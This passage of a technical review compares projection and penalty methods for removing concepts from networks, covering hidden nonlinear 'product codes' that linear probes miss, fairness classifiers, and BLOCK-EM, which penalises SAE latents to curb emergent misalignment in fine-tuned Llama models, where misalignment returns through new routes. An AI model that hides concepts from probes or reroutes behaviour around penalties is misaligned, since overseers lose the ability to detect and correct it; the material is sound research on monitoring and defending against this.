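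They projected out the pattern rather than the filter. When they projected out the filter instead, a new linear probe could still read $x_u$ perfectly, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

They measured how well a linear probe predicted $x_u$ from the projected activation, scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $x_u$ that the probe explains. They also measured the network's accuracy immediately after a fresh projection, which can be compared with the best accuracy that any predictor could reach without $x_u$. If the network exceeds that accuracy, it must still be using the concept in a form that the projection misses, whereas a lower score means that it has also lost some of the core features.

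| Runs | Recomputed every | Linear probe's $R^2$ | Accuracy after a fresh projection | Best accuracy without $x_u$ | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 10 steps or fewer | At most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| One seed | 20, 50 or 100 steps | 0.90 to 0.93 | About 0.50 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| Five seeds | 20 steps | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.608 | 0.792 |
| Five seeds | Never | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.608 | 0.792 |

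In the one-seed runs with slow refits, the network had time to rebuild a linear copy between refits. The next projection deleted that copy but also reduced accuracy to chance, because the copy shared its direction with core features. The worked example shows this overlap at $t = 3$, when the encoder's output is $(x_c + 0.475\,x_u,\ x_u)$, so the activation moves along $(0.475,\ 1)$ when $x_u$ changes. Replacing the old projection with one along this direction removes $x_u$ completely but leaves an output of only $0.62\,x_c$. The error then correlates with the missing concept again, and the network starts rebuilding the copy.

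This damage is worst soon after a rebuild. In the five runs where the direction was never recomputed during training, a fresh projection in the first 1,000 steps lowered accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56. In the last 2,000 steps, it lowered accuracy only to between 0.57 and 0.60, close to the 0.608 achievable without $x_u$. Between those two periods, the readout kept changing and the core and unwanted directions slowly separated.

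With the fast refits, the network kept using the concept in a form that the linear probe could not detect and the projection could not remove. Accuracy stayed at 0.80, far above what is possible without $x_u$, and a small nonlinear probe recovered the concept with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The linear probe recovered almost nothing, so checking it alone would make the fast refits look successful.

### The product code

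Two ReLU units are enough to show how this works. Let $c$ be a core feature that takes the value 2 or −2, and let $u$ be an unwanted feature that takes the value 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. One unit computes $\max(0,\ c+u)$ and the other computes $\max(0,\ u-c)$.

| $c$ | $u$ | First unit | Second unit | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
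| −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The average activation is $(1.5,\ 1.5)$ when $u = 1$ and $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ when $u = -1$, so the difference of means points along $(1,1)$. Projecting out this direction leaves only the difference between the two units, shown in the last column. This difference averages zero for both values of $u$, so the projection has achieved linear erasure. But its absolute value is 3 when $u = 1$ and 1 when $u = -1$, so a later ReLU block can recover $u$ exactly by taking the absolute value and subtracting 2.

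For any values of the two features, the difference between the units is

$$c + \frac{c\,u}{\max(|c|,\,|u|)}.$$

The second term has the sign of the product $cu$. On average it carries no information about $u$, but combined with the sign of $c$ it gives the sign of $u$. Fel and colleagues call this a *product code*. In their five runs with a refit every 20 steps, a formula of this kind explained 92% to 94% of the variation in the hidden code. The formula multiplies $x_u$ by a combination of core features and divides the result by the length of the input.

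The code for $x_u$ was present before any refitting. Even in an untrained network, a nonlinear probe could read $x_u$ after the linear part was removed, with an $R^2$ of about 0.94. Continued training only strengthened the code and enabled the block above to decode it.

This also explains why the frequency of refits matters. A new linear copy is useful at once, because the readout already reads the direction in which it grows. The product code is useless until the block above can decode it, and learning to decode it helps little while the code is weak, so the code and its decoder both start with weak gradients. But each refit removes the linear copy and leaves the code intact. If refits are frequent enough, the code keeps growing while the linear copy repeatedly restarts from zero.

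When the direction was never recomputed, the linear copy removed the error and the code shrank from about 9% of the activation's size to 5–6%. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models: if a feature is reliably supplied at a fixed place in the activation, training gradually removes the model's other encodings of it.

### Why the code needs a nonlinear reader

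A linear readout can't use the product code to reduce the error, because after an exact projection the error is proportional to $x_u$, and the code is uncorrelated with $x_u$. Training therefore creates no pressure to strengthen the code. Fel and colleagues prove this for squared error when the network has fitted the core features exactly.

They then removed the block above the projection, so that a linear readout received the activation directly. With a refit every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance after about 600 steps in all five runs and stayed there. Each rebuilt copy used the direction of the core features, and each refit deleted some of both until nothing useful remained. In a single run with a refit every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe could still recover $x_u$ with an $R^2$ of 0.93 while the network's accuracy was 0.50. A successful nonlinear probe thus shows that the information is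 present at that layer, but whether the behaviour can return depends on whether the layers above can decode that information, as they could decode the background in the waterbird experiment with LEACE.

Fel and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a code that survives a linear projection must be uncorrelated with $x_u$ and, in a ReLU network without biases, must also depend on the core features. They don't prove that training will find such a code, or how often the projection must be refitted for this to happen. Their simulations gave different results when the projection was refitted every 20 steps. The one-seed run ended with a linear copy, while all five runs in the other experiment rebuilt a linear copy for roughly the first 500 steps and then switched to the product code. The boundary between 10 and 20 steps in the one-seed runs may therefore depend on the seed or the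 task.

Large models may behave differently. When Fel and colleagues trained language models against a harmfulness probe that they refitted after every update, a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's, about the same gap as in models trained without the penalty. Linear probes refitted after training still detected harmfulness well, so the penalty had never removed the linear signal, and there may have been little to gain from encoding it nonlinearly. A network could also encode a concept in more complicated ways than as a product of two features, such as across several core features, layers or tokens, which the probes in these experiments might not detect.

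## Direct comparisons in classifiers

Penalties and projections are easiest to compare in classifiers, because an experimenter can choose a shortcut, decide how well it predicts the training labels, and test the classifier on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The earliest comparisons used text, and the aim was to keep an author's race or gender from affecting the classifier's decisions.

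### Race and gender in text

The usual penalty was adversarial. A small second network, the adversary, learns to predict race from the activation, while the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

so the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a classifier this way to predict the sentiment of tweets. The adversary ended up at 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. They then trained a new network of the same design on the same activations, and it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On tweets that had played no part in the training it reached 59.7%. Without any adversary the figure was 64.5%, so the penalty had removed some of the information but not all of it.

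Chance accuracy during training thus shows only that one particular adversary has failed. Stronger penalties helped a little. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new network's accuracy to 54.8%, but the classifier could no longer learn sentiment with ten adversaries, or with a single adversary at $\lambda = 5$.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for chest X-rays. In a classifier for edema (fluid in the lungs), a probe for demographic information scored an AUROC of 0.961. Ensembles of adversaries lowered this to between 0.521 and 0.771, depending on the setting, while the AUROC for edema fell from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828.

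INLP, the method of repeated projections, was the main alternative. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to the hidden layer of a trained sentiment classifier and then retrained only the final layer. They measured fairness by the gap between two racial groups in the true-positive rate, the share of tweets of a given sentiment that the classifier labels correctly. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, INLP lowered the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, INLP lowered the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Race helped to predict sentiment in these data, so removing it may explain some of the lost accuracy.

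*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compares the two methods on the same task.

| Measure | INLP | One adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Gap in true-positive rate (percentage points) | 25.1 | 13.0 |
| Protected attribute predicted from the activation | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Protected attribute predicted from the output | 66.2% | 61.5% |

INLP hid the attribute in the activation better than the other method, but its decisions were less fair and revealed more about the attribute. Ranking the two methods by probe accuracy would have favoured the one with the larger fairness gap. This is another example of the difference between expression and reliance. The older literature mostly scored methods by how accurately a probe could still predict the attribute, so it is a poor guide to which method changes decisions.

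### When the probe learns the wrong feature

Both methods use a predictor of the concept to decide what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a predictor can also use features of the main task, even when the concept's own feature is enough to predict the concept perfectly.

Suppose, for example, that the activation is $(z_m, z_p)$, where $z_m$ is the task feature and the sign of $z_p$ gives the concept. The inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ have the concept, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$ do not, and all four are equally common. A probe that reads only $z_p$ and a probe along $(1,1)$ both classify every input correctly. The nearest inputs are at distance 1 from the first probe's decision boundary, while every input is at distance $\sqrt2$ from the second's. Training that maximises the margin, the distance from the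 boundary to the nearest input, therefore gives the probe along $(1,1)$. This probe has the larger margin because $z_m$ happens to have the same sign as $z_p$ on the two inputs that are hardest to separate.

Projecting out $(1,1)$ replaces the task feature with

$$z_m' = \tfrac12\,(z_m - z_p).$$

The projection makes a fair classifier, one that read only $z_m$ and so ignored the concept, depend on the concept. The difference of means is $(0,1)$ here, and projecting it out would have left $z_m$ unchanged. But the difference of means would also have a $z_m$ component if the concept and the task label were correlated over the whole dataset, so it needs to be estimated on balanced data.

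Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. One detected number words in a sentence, and the concept was the sentence's length. The number-word and length labels agreed on 80% of the examples given to INLP. By the seventh round, when accuracy began to drop, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Further rounds reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Accuracy also fell to chance in a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept, whenever the two labels were correlated at all.

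Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in these tests. Retraining its last layer, as Ravfogel and colleagues do, might have recovered some of the accuracy. The result still undermines amnesic probing, in which a drop in performance after INLP counts as evidence that the model was using the concept, because these models lost accuracy without using it.

Adversarial training did no better. It reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, made no significant difference on two Twitter datasets, and caused a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it. This is partly because chance accuracy is the wrong target for the adversary when the task and concept labels are correlated. If the two labels agree 80% of the time, an adversary can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from an activation that contains only the task label, so that accuracy is consistent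 with both complete removal and hardly any.

### Gradient penalties in image models

A gradient penalty doesn't require training an adversary. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced RR-ClArC, which penalises the squared slope of the output along a fixed concept direction, the same quantity that Fel and colleagues penalised. They froze every layer up to the penalised one so that the direction would stay valid. They compared RR-ClArC with P-ClArC, a projection method from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). P-ClArC sets the component along the direction to its average over images without the artefact, instead of to zero.

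The comparison covered three networks and four datasets. The researchers planted a shortcut in three of the datasets: extra brightness in X-rays of hands, a hidden message in the pixel values of skin photographs, and a timestamp on ImageNet photographs. The fourth, CelebA, has a natural shortcut, because the celebrities photographed wearing collars are rarely blonde. For four of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, the table gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the shortcut.

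| Network and dataset | No correction | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, hand X-rays | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

On images with the artefact, the penalty beat the projection in eleven of the twelve combinations and tied in the other. The two were within 4 points in four combinations. With EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, the projection preserved accuracy on clean images but reached only 55.0% on images with collars, against 77.6% for the penalty. In the three combinations with the largest gaps, about 32 to 46 points, the projection also lowered accuracy on clean images. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) also finds that P-ClArC lowers accuracy on clean images,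 and that projecting only when a condition is met reduces this loss.

The test favours the penalty in one respect. The penalised networks had ten epochs to adapt to the constraint, while the projection was added to a finished network whose later layers had not been trained on projected activations. Part of the gap may therefore come from when the constraint was added, rather than from whether it was soft or hard.

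Regardless of this, the penalty has the advantage that it can target a single class. A timestamp is a shortcut for recognising a tench (a fish) but fair evidence for a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues penalised the slope of the tench output only, and the network kept its accuracy on clocks and similar classes. Projection changes the activation that all classes share, and it lowered accuracy on those classes.

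### Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut

The most direct comparison is the Waterbirds experiment by Fel and colleagues, partly described above. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability research company that invites anyone training or fine-tuning a model to get in touch (*Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*). Goodfire's *intentional design* argues for using interpretability to steer training. The company therefore has a stake in the penalties doing well. The penalties are also the researchers' own methods, while the projections serve as baselines.

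The training set contained 2,066 birds pasted onto backgrounds so that every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. Methods that reweight exceptions to this pattern can't work here because the training set has none. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds. The score was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. A classifier that used only the background would score zero.

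The background direction is the average difference in activation between the two backgrounds, measured on 64 birds that were each shown on both. Using the same bird in each pair cancels out the bird's own contribution. Each classifier was trained on DINOv2 features with one of seven penalties, or with an ordinary projection, INLP or LEACE. The seven penalties include the gradient and gradient-times-input penalties. They also include *noise*, which penalises the change in output when a random amount is added along the direction, and *shuffle*, which penalises the change when the component along the direction is replaced with another image's.

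The outcome depended on whether the encoder could train and where the constraint was.

| Setting | Worst-group accuracy with penalties | Probes under penalties | Probes under projection, INLP and LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | Above 94% | Original probe works as before | Original probe near chance |
| Encoder trainable, last layer | 93% to 97.7% | Original probe near 1.0 for some penalties, near chance for the most accurate | Original and nonlinear probes both fail |
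| Encoder trainable, block 9 | 85.9% to 93.8% | Original probe at 0.98 to 1.0 | Original probe at chance, nonlinear probe still works |

With the encoder frozen, projection, INLP and LEACE were about as accurate as the penalties, and all of them came near the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Freezing the encoder prevents rerouting, so the methods differed only in what a probe could detect afterwards. That difference is smaller than it looks, because Fel and colleagues applied the probes after the projection. The frozen encoder still computes the background just before the projection, so a developer can monitor the background with a probe placed there.

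When the whole network was trainable, ordinary training reached 51.6%. Penalties applied at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. With the gradient, noise and SmoothGrad penalties (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly perturbed activations), the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly. With the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, even a new nonlinear probe could not detect it, which suggests that the encoder had stopped representing the background. A developer who needs the network to keep recognising a concept, such as harmfulness, would have to give up a few points of accuracy or use the stop-gradient described earlier.

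### Why projection did worse at block 9

At block 9, an intermediate layer, every penalty gave higher accuracy than the projection, INLP or LEACE. Among the penalties, shuffle gave the highest accuracy, at 93.8%, and gradient times input gave the lowest, at 85.9%.

The probe results suggest that this happened because the layers above block 9 could rebuild the background and pass it to the classifier, where it was still useful for classification. As described earlier, a nonlinear probe could still read the background after LEACE, and two layers later linear probes could too. The average activations for land and water were equal, but the activations still spread out in different directions for the two backgrounds. Using only the two directions of greatest variation, a nonlinear probe could tell land from water with an AUROC of 0.842.

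A penalty on reliance applied at the same layer has less of this weakness, because it measures the effect on the final output. If later layers use the component along the direction, linearly or not, the slope or the shuffled output shows it. The penalty still doesn't detect a copy of the background in a different direction. This may be why accuracy with the penalties was lower at block 9 than at the last layer, although Fel and colleagues don't establish the cause.

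### Following a direction that moves

These results relied on re-estimating the background direction every 100 training steps. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed instead, worst-group accuracy still rose, but the direction representing the background drifted steadily away from the penalised one, whereas it barely moved in training without a penalty. The classifier was becoming insensitive to the old direction while the encoder came to represent the background along a new one, as the linear theory predicts.

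They tested re-estimating the direction with the gradient-times-input penalty at the last layer, using ten random seeds. When they updated the direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they updated it only every 5,000 steps, the classifier began relying on the background again between updates. Each update then temporarily lowered accuracy because it suddenly penalised that reliance.

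Frequent updates of a projection led the small simulated network discussed earlier to encode the concept nonlinearly. That didn't happen under this penalty, since the nonlinear probe at the last layer failed along with the linear ones. The experiments differ in constraint, task and network, so they don't show which difference matters. One difference is that the bird alone is enough to label every training image, whereas the simulated network needed the unwanted feature to reach its best accuracy.

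How often to update depends on how fast the network changes. The encoder's learning rate in this test was only $10^{-6}$, and a higher rate would require more frequent updates. Each update also uses the paired images, so a suitable set must be available throughout training.

### Choosing the direction

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. With a frozen encoder and the gradient-times-input penalty, using the difference of means as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images.

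In the earlier example $h = (c+n,\ n)$, the difference of means is $(1,0)$ and the probe points along $(1,-1)$. A linear classifier with weights $(1,1)$ has zero slope along the probe direction, so a penalty on that slope is zero even though the classifier's output, $c + 2n$, depends fully on the concept. A classifier with zero slope along $(1,0)$ can only use the second entry, which contains none of $c$.

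Fel and colleagues also tried directions between and beyond these two, by maximising

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma,$$

where $R^2(v)$ is how well the component along $v$ predicts the concept and $V(v)$ is how much that component varies. At $\gamma = 0$ only prediction counts, and the result is the direction of a least-squares probe. At $\gamma = 1$ it is exactly the difference of means. For very large $\gamma$ it is the direction in which activations vary most, whatever the cause. Accuracy was worst at $\gamma = 0$, at 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It levelled off between 1 and 2 and then declined. The difference of means isn't uniquely good, then, but it lies in the good range and needs no tuning.

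Researchers outside Goodfire had found the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues added an artefact to images and measured how the activations changed. They compared the average change with a direction based on the covariance between activation and label. For a yes-or-no concept, this direction is the difference of means. Its cosine similarity with the average change was over 0.9, while directions from four kinds of trained probe were below 0.6. Penalising the covariance-based direction also gave the best accuracy on biased images. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise recommends covariance-based directions, which it calls patterns, for correcting a model, and probe directions, or filters, for detecting a concept.

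### One direction or several

Removing more directions can help if the first ones were badly chosen. Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten directions found by INLP with ten taken from word pairs such as "he" and "she". A linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy after they projected out the word-pair directions, compared with 54.4% after INLP. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* shows that later rounds of INLP may add little. Projecting out the difference of means and then some random directions gave scores similar to INLP's on the bias tests, so the later rounds probably weren't finding subtler traces of gender.

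Fel and colleagues tested a different case, a concept that takes several forms, using chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. The task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see in the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder.

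Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Penalties and projections both closed most of this gap using a single drain direction computed from annotated images, as expected with a frozen encoder.

They then tried to find the shortcut without drain labels. They trained an SAE on the encoder's activations, kept the 120 latents that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung, and had a language model rate each latent from the images that activated it most. In one version of the prompt, they asked about tubes and drains. In the other, they asked only for cues that aren't evidence of the disease, and the model also picked out electrodes, text and image borders. They used the chosen latents to sort images into likely and unlikely shortcut cases, and formed 240 pairs from these images. The average difference within pairs gave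 one direction, and the main ways those differences varied gave the rest.

Eight directions worked better than one, whether the pairs came from the language model or from annotations. With several directions from the language model's ratings, the gradient and gradient-times-input penalties matched or exceeded training on balanced data. One direction may not capture every drain, because drains enter from either side and follow different courses. The extra directions may also have covered other shortcuts, such as the image borders.

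However, the claim to have exceeded balanced training is weak. The test set had 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the standard error at 56% accuracy is about 10 points. Training with three random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because the test patients are the same each time.

### What has to be known in advance

All these methods need someone to identify the concept first. Elazar and Goldberg had race labels, Dreyer and colleagues knew which images contained the artefact, and the Waterbirds direction came from pairs that differed only in the background. A developer who can produce such pairs could often label them and add them to the training data, which would break the perfect correlation without any change to the loss. The methods are most useful when examples of the concept are available but correctly labelled counterexamples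 for the task are scarce.

The chest X-ray test only partly relaxes this requirement. The second prompt never mentioned drains, but Fel and colleagues chose the penalty weight and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which can't be computed without drain labels. A developer who didn't suspect drains would not have had that score for tuning.

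## Penalties on internal features during fine-tuning

The classifier methods need someone to name the shortcut in advance. BLOCK-EM, a penalty on SAE latents, instead needs a model that is already misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tune a model on bad advice with no safeguard and look for the latents responsible for its misalignment. They then restart fine-tuning from the original model and penalise those latents.

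The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 latents that Goodfire had trained on the output of layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. The fine-tuning data were 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice.

### Finding latents that control misalignment

Many latents change during fine-tuning without affecting the model's behaviour. To find the ones that influence it, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and selected latents in three stages.

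The first step was to measure how much each latent's average value changed from the original model to the misaligned one, and to keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.

They then tested whether each of these latents could both induce and repair misalignment. To induce it, they steered the original model along the latent's direction, raising or lowering the latent as fine-tuning had. To repair it, they steered the misaligned model the opposite way. The latent's score was the rise in misalignment in the original model plus the fall in the misaligned one. For example, a latent that raised misalignment from 0% to 15% in the original model and lowered it from 40% to 30% in the misaligned one would score 25 points. They kept up to 80 latents.

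Strong steering can also make a model's answers incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so a latent could seem to repair the model just by making its answers incoherent. In the last stage, they therefore tried a range of strengths for each latent and used the strongest one at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They discarded latents that couldn't do both jobs and kept the 20 with the largest repair effect.

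Each of the 20 latents then gets the one-sided squared penalty described earlier. If a latent that rises with misalignment is at 0.5 in the frozen original model and at 0.6 in the model under training, the penalty is $0.1^2\lambda$, which is 10 when $\lambda$ is 1,000. If the latent falls to 0.2, the penalty is zero. The penalty applies only to the tokens of the training answers, so it doesn't directly constrain the same latents on other prompts.

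### How well it worked

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 other prompts. Two language models rated the severity of misalignment in each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

The original model gave no misaligned answers, but after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of its answers were misaligned. Setting $\lambda$ to 1,000 reduced this to 21%, with almost no incoherence. Setting $\lambda$ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent, off-topic or absurd. Across most of this range, the model kept giving wrong financial advice, as the training data required.

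Much of the incoherence seems to have come from the layers above the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the first 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level even with $\lambda$ at 50,000.

Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data, such as wrong legal advice and code with security holes. Averaged over six domains, a $\lambda$ of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models followed the narrow training task 4.14% less often, in relative terms. Repeating the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with new latents for each, also gave large reductions in misalignment.

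*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that misalignment rates like these are sensitive to the small set of questions, the choice of judge and the threshold. In this test, an answer that improves from a 4 to a 3 no longer counts as misaligned. The paper's benchmark also shows that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, so a lower rate needn't mean less of every kind of misbehaviour. Still, a fall from 40% to 2.8% across three random seeds is too large for a few borderline ratings to explain.

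### Which latents, and which layer

Penalising 20 random latents had no effect on misalignment. Penalising the 20 whose values had shifted most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced it only partly, so the steering tests were worth the extra work.

The direction of the penalty mattered too. The effect was much weaker when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same 20 latents but shuffled which ones they penalised for rising and which for falling. It was also weaker when they penalised only the rising latents or only the falling ones.

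Misalignment fell as the set of penalised latents grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so the drop apparently required a large enough set.

The paper also tests 15 other sets of 20 to 100 latents, drawn from different misaligned models and ranked in different ways. Larger sets generally reduced misalignment further but made the model follow its training task less closely, and a strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training. Among sets of equal size, the source of the latents made little difference. A set of 42 latents did best across the six domains, but the paper gives conflicting figures for it. The reported reduction in misalignment is between 95% and 98%, and the reported improvement on the training task is either 25% or 40%.

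Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the penalty much less effective at layer 32, the last layer, than at layer 20, even though a penalty at the last layer would seem harder to bypass because no layers follow it. The comparison is confounded, because the SAE they used at layer 32 came from the base version of Llama and not the instruction-tuned version they were training.

### Penalising outputs instead

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives.

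- *KL regularisation* penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original model's.
- *Inoculation prompting* asks for the bad behaviour explicitly in the training prompts, so that the model has less reason to adopt it when nobody asks.
- *Preventative steering* adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during training and takes it away afterwards. The weights then don't have to move towards the trait to fit the data.
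- Steering after training pushes the finished model away from the trait.

BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of them, averaged over the six domains, at comparable performance on the training task. The test may favour it slightly, because the prompts for selecting latents and those for testing come from related collections, though they don't overlap, and at high $\lambda$ the penalty worked better on the selection prompts than on the test prompts.

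KL regularisation is attractive when rerouting is a concern because it penalises changes in the model's output, whichever direction or layer carries the behaviour. However, it penalises wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. On a training example with bad financial advice, it penalises the model for learning the advice itself.

The size of this cost is clearest in experiments by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, who compared an output penalty with a penalty on features. Their losses were

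$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $x$ joins together the activations from every fifth layer. The second penalty, called LDIFS, discourages any change in those activations, whereas BLOCK-EM penalises 20 latents in one direction each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions from the training domain. A good method lowers the first number and preserves the second.

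| Training data | No penalty | KL, $\lambda = 0.1$ | LDIFS, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.6 / 53.0 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 26.8 / 22.0 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 20.2 / 51.3 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 24.4 / 17.7 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset, but it also cut what the model learned in the training domain by 31–62%. With a weaker penalty ($\lambda = 0.03$), the model trained on medical advice learned its domain fully, but general misalignment fell only by about half, to 10.3%.

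Performance on harmless tasks can suffer in the same way. Kaczér and colleagues made up an arithmetic task in which the plus and times signs swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 0% because the original model assigns very low probability to the right answers. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the original model also couldn't answer, so the arithmetic result may be an extreme case.

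LDIFS had almost no effect on anything. The model learned its training domain as well as it did without the penalty, which suggests that LDIFS was too weak to constrain the training at all. The result therefore doesn't show that penalties on features are ineffective. Kaczér and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 and saw no trend. The values in BLOCK-EM ran into the thousands, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

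Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing in 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples instead of using a penalty. They chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does. In the 7B model, this reduced general misalignment by 94% on average and barely affected learning in the training domain. Preventative steering reduced general misalignment slightly more, by 97%, but weakened learning in the training domain on three of the four datasets. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, steering lowered accuracy from 91% to 66% or less, depending on its strength. Most of these results come from single training runs, but they suggest that where a developer can add good data, changing which behaviour is reinforced is a serious alternative to any constraint on the model's internals.

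### Misalignment comes back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one epoch, misalignment gradually returned at every penalty strength they tried, including strong ones. With $\lambda$ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs, not far below the 40% after one epoch without a penalty. These longer runs used a constant learning rate, set so that the first epoch changed the weights about as much as the earlier single-epoch runs had.

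The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so on the training answers the 20 latents remained near their original values or on the safe side of them. The training loss therefore hadn't simply overpowered the penalty. We would expect this if the gradient rebuilds a concept along an unpenalised direction. In the simple model of that process, a stronger penalty didn't slow the rebuilding either.

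Stopping training early is a partial remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping in time avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. But in BLOCK-EM's setting, one epoch without the penalty was already too long to avoid misalignment. The penalty helped by delaying the misalignment, but a developer who uses it has to keep testing for its return.

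### Where the new route runs

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be true at once. The SAE's latents may have changed their meaning during fine-tuning, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right features. The 20 latents may have covered only some of the directions at layer 20 that lead to misalignment. Or the layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't train, may have learned to produce misalignment in some other way.

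As evidence that the latents kept their meaning, they report that the SAE reconstructed layer 20's activations as well late in training as early on. They call this a sanity check, but it is weak, because the reconstruction could be just as good if one latent took over another's role. They also cite earlier findings that SAE features mostly keep their function between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which makes a large drift less likely but doesn't test for it in these runs.

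The evidence about later layers is much better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training runs, and misalignment still returned. Since the frozen layers kept their original weights, the earlier layers must have learned to produce activations that the original later layers turn into misaligned answers. Fel and colleagues saw three escapes in their classifiers (a new direction, disappearance and a nonlinear code), and this result counts against a code that the later layers would have to be trained to use. It shows that misalignment can return without changes in the later layers, but such changes may still contribute when those layers are free to train.

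Ustaomeroglu and Qu examined the model with 32% misalignment, in which every layer had been trained. They used *activation patching*, which means replacing an activation in one model with the corresponding activation from another. For each token the model generated, they replaced the activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The retrained later layers therefore couldn't produce misalignment by themselves.

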